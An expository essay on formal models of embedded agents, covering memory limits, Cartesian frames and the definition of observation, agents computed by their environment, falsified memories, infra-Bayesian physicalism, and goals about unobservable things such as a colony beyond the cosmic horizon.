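For example, an agent with ten two-coloured memory cells has 1,024 possible states. Suppose a light flashes once every 2,000 steps and the agent receives no other input. In the dark, each state depends only on the previous one, so some state must recur within 1,024 steps, and the agent then repeats the same loop until the next flash. Its state just before the flash is therefore one it has already been in during the same period of darkness. If it predicts the flash correctly, it must also have predicted one earlier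 in that period, when none came.

With an eleventh cell, the agent would have 2,048 states, enough to count to 2,000. It could also keep count by making marks outside itself, as people do on a calendar. Enough memory therefore removes any particular failure of this kind, whereas Breuer's limit applies to an observer of any size. But however much memory an agent has, some regular patterns are too long for it to track.

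A small agent may do best to keep revising an approximate model instead of looking for a final one. To make this precise, Lewandowski and colleagues define an agent's "interactivity" as

K(future) − K(future | past)

where K(future) is the length of the shortest program that produces the agent's future inputs and outputs, and K(future | past) is the length of the shortest program that does so when given its past ones. Interactivity is high when an agent's behaviour is complex but its past makes it predictable. They prove that the greatest interactivity an agent can achieve is at most its capacity, plus a constant, and at least a fixed fraction of its capacity, minus a constant.

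They also prove that an agent seeking interactivity does worse if it stops learning, but this result depends on how they measure interactivity. Since K is uncomputable in general, their practical measure compares the errors of a predictor that keeps learning with those of a frozen copy. If the predictor stops learning, the two are identical and the score is zero. An agent with another goal might lose nothing by stopping, just as a thermostat that already keeps a room at the right temperature does not need to learn more.

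In experiments by Lewandowski and colleagues, agents observed only their own previous actions and tried to maximise this score. Deep linear networks, whose layers only add and multiply by fixed weights, maintained their scores, and larger ones scored higher. The scores of networks with the nonlinear layers common in modern AI collapsed. The researchers caution that the networks had at most four layers, and that an unstable training method may explain part of the difference.

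## How formal models of embedded agents define observation and treat the unobserved

AIXI and the agent in a POMDP both receive an observation at every step, through a channel that the model's definition includes. The laws of physics don't specify such a channel for an embedded agent. When someone sees a tiger, light enters the eye, changes molecules in the retina and sets off signals in the optic nerve and then the brain. Physics describes all these stages in the same terms and doesn't specify at which one the observation begins.

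### Cartesian frames

In 2020 the mathematician Scott Garrabrant, a co-author of *Embedded Agency*, proposed defining observation in terms of choice. In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, he criticises traditional models for treating the agent and its environment as basic things with a "simple, stable input-output relation".

A Cartesian frame consists of a set A of options for the agent, a set E of options for the environment, and a rule that gives the resulting world a·e for each agent option a and environment option e. The environment's options are the ways that everything outside the agent could be. A small frame fits in a table, with a row for each of the agent's options and a column for each of the environment's.

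The same world can have many frames. In *Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021) give the example of a corporation. One frame might treat the whole corporation as a single agent, while another might treat only the sales department as the agent and the rest of the corporation as part of its environment. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) describes a frame as a dualistic way of dividing up the world in which the agent is still embedded.

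Garrabrant's main example is an agent that may take an umbrella. Let ur be the world in which it has the umbrella and it rains, ns the world in which it has no umbrella and the sun shines, and so on. An agent that must decide without knowing the weather has two options:

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | ur | us |
| Leave it | nr | ns |

If the agent can check the weather first, it has four:

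| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | ur | us |
| Leave it | nr | ns |
| Take it only if it rains | ur | ns |
| Take it only if it is sunny | nr | us |

### Observation as the power to condition a choice

An event S is a set of worlds. For example, rain is the event {ur, nr}. Garrabrant's definition is that the agent can observe S if, for any two options a₀ and a₁, it also has an option a such that, for every e in E,

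- if a·e is in S, then a·e = a₀·e;
- if a·e is not in S, then a·e = a₁·e.

In other words, the agent can carry out the plan "if S, do a₀; otherwise, do a₁" for any two of its options.

The agent in the first table cannot observe rain, because the plan "if it rains, take the umbrella; otherwise, leave it" would need a row containing ur and ns, and the table has no such row. The second table has a row for every way of combining an entry from the rain column with one from the sun column, so its agent can carry out every such plan and can observe rain.

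Neither table includes eyes, sensors or records. An agent that can observe two events can also observe whether both happen, whether either happens, and whether one of them fails to happen. Like a processor in Halpern and Moses's framework, it is treated as knowing everything that follows from its evidence.

The definition does not assume an input channel, but it does assume a set of options, and Garrabrant and colleagues treat the agent's free choice among them as basic. If the world is deterministic and the model fixes its exact starting state, only one thing can happen, so the table has only one cell. Physics specifies neither an input channel nor what an agent could have done, so whoever builds the frame has to decide what counts as an option.

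### Why an agent cannot observe what it controls

An agent can ensure S if every world in some row is in S, and can prevent S if no world in some row is in S. If it can do both, it controls S. Garrabrant proved that an agent never both controls and observes the same event, provided the environment has at least one option. Suppose that a₁ ensures S, a₀ prevents S, and the agent can observe S. Choose any e:

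1. Since the agent can observe S, it has an option a that copies a₀ in worlds in S and a₁ in all other worlds.
2. If a·e is in S, then a·e = a₀·e, which is not in S.
3. If a·e is not in S, then a·e = a₁·e, which is in S.

Both cases are contradictory. The plan in step 1 prevents S if S happens and ensures S if it doesn't, much as Wolpert's lamp was on exactly when the computer answered that it would be off.

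Because the proof uses only one column, it shows the stronger result that an agent cannot observe S if, in even one state of the environment, its choice decides whether S happens. An event that an agent can both observe and ensure must therefore happen in every cell of the table, and an event that it can both observe and prevent never happens.

This is an unusual sense of "observe". A man who has taken his umbrella can see that he has it, but in the frame he cannot observe this, because it depends on his choice. A bystander with only one option can observe every event, because any conditional plan he makes amounts to taking that option. The three-bit observer that copied B had one starting value and one law to follow. A frame with that as its only option would count it as observing both B and C, even though it never interacted with C. Garrabrant accepts such results on the grounds that, in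 a theory about choices, the nearest thing to an input is whatever a choice can depend on.

Observability also depends on how much detail the worlds include. Suppose they include whether the agent looked outside, and that it looks only when it follows one of the two conditional options. The plan "if it rains, take the umbrella without looking; otherwise, leave it without looking" is then impossible, so the agent can no longer observe rain. It can observe rain again in a frame where it always looks and chooses only what to do next. An embedded agent can learn about an object only by interacting with it, so this problem is likely to arise whenever a frame describes the interaction and lets the agent avoid interacting.

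A frame also does not represent time. If Alice's options are complete strategies for a game of chess in which she moves first, she cannot observe Bob's first move, because her own first move cannot depend on it. Garrabrant deals with this by treating her first move as part of the environment instead of the agent. In the new frame, Alice can observe Bob's first move but can no longer control her own. As the game continues, she can observe more of it but has less left to control.

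### A star beyond the horizon

A frame can also represent an event from which no signal will ever arrive. Suppose that a star beyond our event horizon either explodes today (x) or does not (y), while the agent decides about its umbrella:

| | The star explodes | It does not |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | ux | uy |
| Leave it | nx | ny |

The agent has no way to take the umbrella only if the star explodes, so under the definition it cannot observe the explosion, which is the right answer. The definition also allows for indirect evidence. If a law guaranteed that the star explodes exactly when a visible twin does, the columns would be "both explode" and "neither explodes", and an agent that saw the twin could condition its choice on the distant star.

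But the table has the same form as the one for an agent that has not checked the weather. The two cases differ only in later frames. Once the agent looks outside, it has a frame in which it can observe rain, but it has no later frame in which it can observe the star while it still has choices that matter. When it has only one option left, it can observe the star too under the definition. Garrabrant gives a similar example of a meteor that strikes before the agent is born. Nothing the agent could do makes a difference in that case, so under the definition it can observe the strike.

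The frame does not explain why the star is out of reach. Its builder has to work that out from physics and omit the conditional rows. The frame also contains no probabilities, so it does not represent any reasons the agent may have for thinking the star exploded.

A less detailed description can remove the star from the frame. If the worlds describe only our side of the horizon, the two columns become identical. Garrabrant and colleagues treat frames that differ only in duplicate rows or columns as representing the same situation, because the duplicates do not affect the agent's choices. Merging the two columns leaves a frame without the star. This merger loses nothing if the agent cares only about what it will see, but it may lose a great deal if the agent cares about people who live near the star.

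### Agents that the environment computes

Cartesian frames do not specify where the agent keeps its memory or what carries out its plans. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2013 interview published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the computer scientist Orseau calls the traditional framework dualist because the process that chooses the agent's actions lies outside the environment. A program on a real computer, by contrast, is part of the world and is computed by it.

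Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, put the agent into its environment in two stages. They first place its program and memory there, so that the environment can alter both, but leave an outside computer to run the program. They then remove that computer, so the environment does all the agent's computing and the agent has only the memory and computing time the environment provides.

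Let π_t be the contents of the agent's memory at step t, including its program. The value of a history is

V(π₁…π_{t−1}) = Σ_{π_t} ρ(π_t | π₁…π_{t−1}) × [γ_t u(π₁…π_t) + V(π₁…π_t)]

Here ρ is the probability that the environment turns the earlier contents into π_t, u measures how good the history is, and γ_t gives less weight to distant steps. Unlike AIXI's rule, which has a "max" for every action AIXI will choose, this formula has no "max" and no separate actions or observations. The only choice is made by the programmers, who pick the initial contents π₁, which can be at most a fixed number of bits long. The best agent is the π₁ with the highest value, and everything after that happens according to the environment's laws.

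Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life. The agent starts as a square of cells, and one pattern inside the square is its "heart". The utility is 1 at each step while the heart survives and 0 afterwards. Moving patterns called gliders can destroy the heart, so a good starting square has to produce something that avoids them. The heart may drift away from its original cells, and the boundary between agent and environment may soon disappear. The formula still works because π_t can be a window onto any part of the environment, or all of it.

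### Records that may be false

An environment that stores an agent's memory can also falsify it. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring study agents whose memories the environment can alter but whose programs it cannot. Such an agent can sometimes prove that its memory is false. If it always chooses actions by a fixed rule, and its memory contains an action that the rule would not have produced, then something has altered the memory.

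However, an environment can make changes that pass this test. Suppose the agent records ten steps, and the environment then deletes the last five and changes the last remaining observation. The agent chose all the remaining actions before that observation, so they still fit its rule. The environment can repeat this forever. After about 1,000 steps, the agent remembers only 500 and the environment has altered its memory 100 times, but the agent cannot detect any of the changes, even with unlimited computing power.

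A reliable watch would reveal the missing steps, but it would not reveal that the environment had replaced memories with the same number of false ones. Orseau and Ring argue that the environment could do this infinitely often to agents that seek reward or accurate predictions, because such agents may settle into predictable behavior. The environment can then calculate what the agent would have done in an invented past and write a matching record. They argue that a knowledge-seeking agent is harder to deceive because nothing can consistently predict its experiments, though they acknowledge a gap in this argument. Encrypting the memory would help in some environments at best, since the agent may not control what its memory contains.

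Unreliable memory can also make it useful to act at random. Suppose an agent has two actions, and from the third step onwards the environment gives it a reward of 1 only if its action differs from the one it took at the second step. Whenever the agent fails, the environment resets its memory to what it was at the second step. A deterministic agent then repeats the same action forever and gets no reward, while an agent that tosses a coin gets an average reward of 1/2 per step.

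An agent that knows its memory may be false has only its present memory m as evidence, and it does not know how many steps have passed. For an agent that only watches, Orseau and Ring propose weighting each possible environment by the times at which it would produce m, with later times counting less. Suppose two environments start out equally probable, step 1 counts 1/2, and each later step counts half as much as the one before. If one environment produces m only at step 1 and the other produces it at steps 2 and 3, their weights are 1/2 and 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8. The odds are 4 to 3 in favor of the first, although the second produces m twice as often. The agent needs a discount like this to keep the sums finite, but nothing in its memory shows that earlier times are more likely.

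### From a physical hypothesis to an experience

Soares, in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, describes the agent's task as using sensory data to infer a universe that contains and computes the agent. A theory of physics is not enough to predict what the agent will see. Even if it gives the position of every particle, it does not identify which particles are the agent.

The obvious remedy is to add a bridge rule, which translates the physical state into the agent's observations and its actions into physical changes. For a robot, the rule might translate a quantum state into the brightness of each pixel in its camera. Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, argue that bridge rules cause several problems:

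- A bridge rule makes the hypothesis longer, perhaps by more than the laws of physics themselves. It takes about as many bits to connect the observations to a clump of dust in space as to a robot, so the agent starts out giving both much the same probability.
- Some events are simple to describe in terms of observations but complicated in terms of physics. For example, "all pixels are black" takes few bits, so a hypothesis in which physics changes whenever that happens is only slightly longer than one in which it doesn't. An agent that favours short hypotheses would seriously consider that throwing a towel over its camera might change the laws of nature.
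- The agent takes its own existence for granted, so it cannot count it in favour of a theory that the theory explains how the agent came to exist, as evolution does for people.

One reply is that a 1,000-bit bridge rule adds at most about 1,000 bits to the total loss of an agent that uses Solomonoff's method. Kosoy and Appel answer that practical methods can do much worse. An agent guessing an n-bit password may need about 2ⁿ attempts, so each extra bit doubles the time.

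The alternative in infra-Bayesian physicalism is to ask which programs a universe runs. A hypothesis covers both the physical state of the world and the outputs of programs, which the agent may not know in advance. An operation called the bridge transform then determines which facts about programs the physical state contains.

Suppose a program tests whether an enormous number is prime, and the agent does not know the answer. On one hypothesis, a screen in the world shows "prime" if the program outputs yes and "not prime" if it outputs no. The state of the screen is compatible with only one output, so this universe runs the program. On another hypothesis, the screen shows "prime" whatever the program outputs. Its state is then compatible with both outputs, so the universe need not be running the program.

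The agent applies this test to its own source code, a program that takes a history of observations and actions and returns the next action. If a universe runs this program on a history, the agent has that experience in that universe. The agent therefore needs no separate rule to identify the robot or its camera. Universes that never run the program do not explain the agent's existence.

The test works only if the agent is uncertain what the programs output. If the agent already knew the number was prime, every possible state of the world would allow only one output, and even a universe of empty space would count as running the program. Ordinary probabilities cause almost the same problem. Kosoy and Appel therefore use infra-Bayesian hypotheses, which can leave an output completely undetermined.

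They also define a remembered history as real only if the universe has run the agent's program on every earlier stage of it. If somebody switches on a copy of the agent with an invented past, that past does not count as real. When the agent compares policies, it considers the effects of its choices only in real histories, because learning is impossible without trusting memory. This gives the agent an assumption about its records but does not help it check them, because a copy with an invented past could hold exactly the same record.

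The theory has other drawbacks. The agent must know its own source code, and Kosoy and Appel had not yet proved that such an agent learns faster than one with bridge rules. The theory also requires that running more programs never makes an outcome worse. An agent that cares only about its own experience of a red room and a green room must therefore rank having both experiences at least as high as having only one, and having one at least as high as having neither, however unpleasant the rooms are. Most people think that some experiences are worse than none, so the theory does not describe their values.

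### Does the spaceship still exist?

Bridge rules link a hypothesis to what an agent observes, but hypotheses also have consequences that no agent will ever observe. In *Belief in the Implied Invisible*, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines sending a photon into empty space. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, the photon will eventually be unable to affect him ever again. He argues that it would be silly to believe the photon then disappears.

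His argument rests on measuring a theory's simplicity with Solomonoff's prior, which penalises the length of a program but not the memory or time it uses. A universe with a billion more galaxies does not need a longer program if the same equations govern them all. But an added law that photons vanish when they can no longer affect us would need extra code. If that code takes 20 bits, the odds against the law are about a million to one.

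Yudkowsky therefore distinguishes between two ways of believing in something invisible. Someone who accepts the ordinary laws is already committed to the photon's continued existence, while someone who thinks a monster ate the photon is adding a belief that the laws do not imply. Yudkowsky recommends believing in invisible things only when testable general laws imply them.

This matters for practical decisions. Suppose people could send a spaceship to found a colony so far away that no message from it could ever return. They would have to decide whether to pay for the mission for the sake of colonists they could never hear from.

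*The Fabric of Real Things* suggests a reply to philosophers who would say that a claim nobody can ever check is meaningless. We can refer to the ship by following causal links back to the shipyard we saw and then forward to the ship it produced. This explains what a claim about the ship means, but not why we should believe it.

A more serious objection is that the argument assumes a preference for simplicity. One hypothesis is that energy is always conserved, and another is that it is conserved only until it crosses our horizon. No record we could ever have would favor one over the other, so the million-to-one odds come entirely from the prior. Yudkowsky replies that he assigns probability to the general laws, which experiments have tested, and not to the photon separately. But the same experiments support the restricted law equally well, so only simplicity favors the unrestricted law, which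 implies that the photon survives.

Readers of Yudkowsky's article made related objections. One argued that conservation of energy is itself an empirical law, so it cannot prove that nothing disappears where we cannot look. Another argued that the division between code and data is arbitrary, since a simulator needs the particles' positions as much as the equations. A third pointed out that a program must also specify where we are in the universe, which is the problem of bridge rules again. The length of a program also depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the law with the exception is shorter.

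None of these objections is a reason to think that the photon vanishes. Someone who rejects simplicity altogether has no reason to expect the laws to hold tomorrow either. Yudkowsky's inference is also safer than most inductions about the shape of the universe, because the ship starts on our side of the horizon and we know what it was like. But the laws imply less about the ship than about its energy, since they do not rule out a collision or a failed engine. To believe that the colonists are alive, we also need estimates of how often ships survive such journeys.

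### Goals about the world

An agent's goals determine whether any of this affects what it does. AIXI receives its reward with its observations, so it has no reason to care about anything that never affects them. If launching the spaceship reduces its reward now and produces none later, AIXI will not launch it, however sure it is that the colony would flourish. It would give up more reward for a convincing film of a flourishing colony, if watching the film brought it enough reward in return.

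An agent can instead have a goal about the world itself. In another of Orseau and Ring's examples from the Game of Life, the goal is to maximize the number of live cells on the entire grid, including cells that never affect the agent. A person who funds the colony for the colonists' sake has a goal of this kind. One reader of Yudkowsky's article gave the less remote example of a sealed box that tortures someone for 50 years and then destroys all the evidence. Nobody outside will ever observe the torture, but most people would still want to prevent it.

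Cartesian frames can represent such a goal as long as the worlds include the unobservable event. If the launch is certain to succeed and people can reach that place no other way, the agent controls whether anyone lives there, because launching the ship ensures it and not launching prevents it. The agent will never see the result, because the ship can cross the horizon but signals from the colony cannot get back to us.

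Goals about the world are harder to define, because the agent's theory of the world may change. An agent built to make paperclips may discover that the best theory of physics describes only quantum fields, not paperclips. It would need a rule for finding paperclips among the fields, and such a rule has the same problems as a bridge rule. Kosoy and Appel propose defining goals in terms of the programs the universe runs. For an agent that values diamonds, the relevant programs would be simulations of the physics that defines diamonds. The agent could then keep its goal when its theory of physics changed, and the goal could concern things it would never observe.

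Goals about the world also make an agent depend more heavily on its prior. Suppose two hypotheses give the same probabilities to all observations under every plan. An agent that cares only about its observations expects the same reward from a given plan under both, so their relative odds don't affect what it does. They can affect what an agent does if it cares about things it will never observe. Suppose an agent values a surviving colony at 100 and the launch at −1, and nothing it observes will show whether ships survive crossing the horizon. If it gives survival a probability of 80 per cent, it expects to gain 79 and launches. At a probability of one in a thousand, it expects to lose 0.9 and stays at home.
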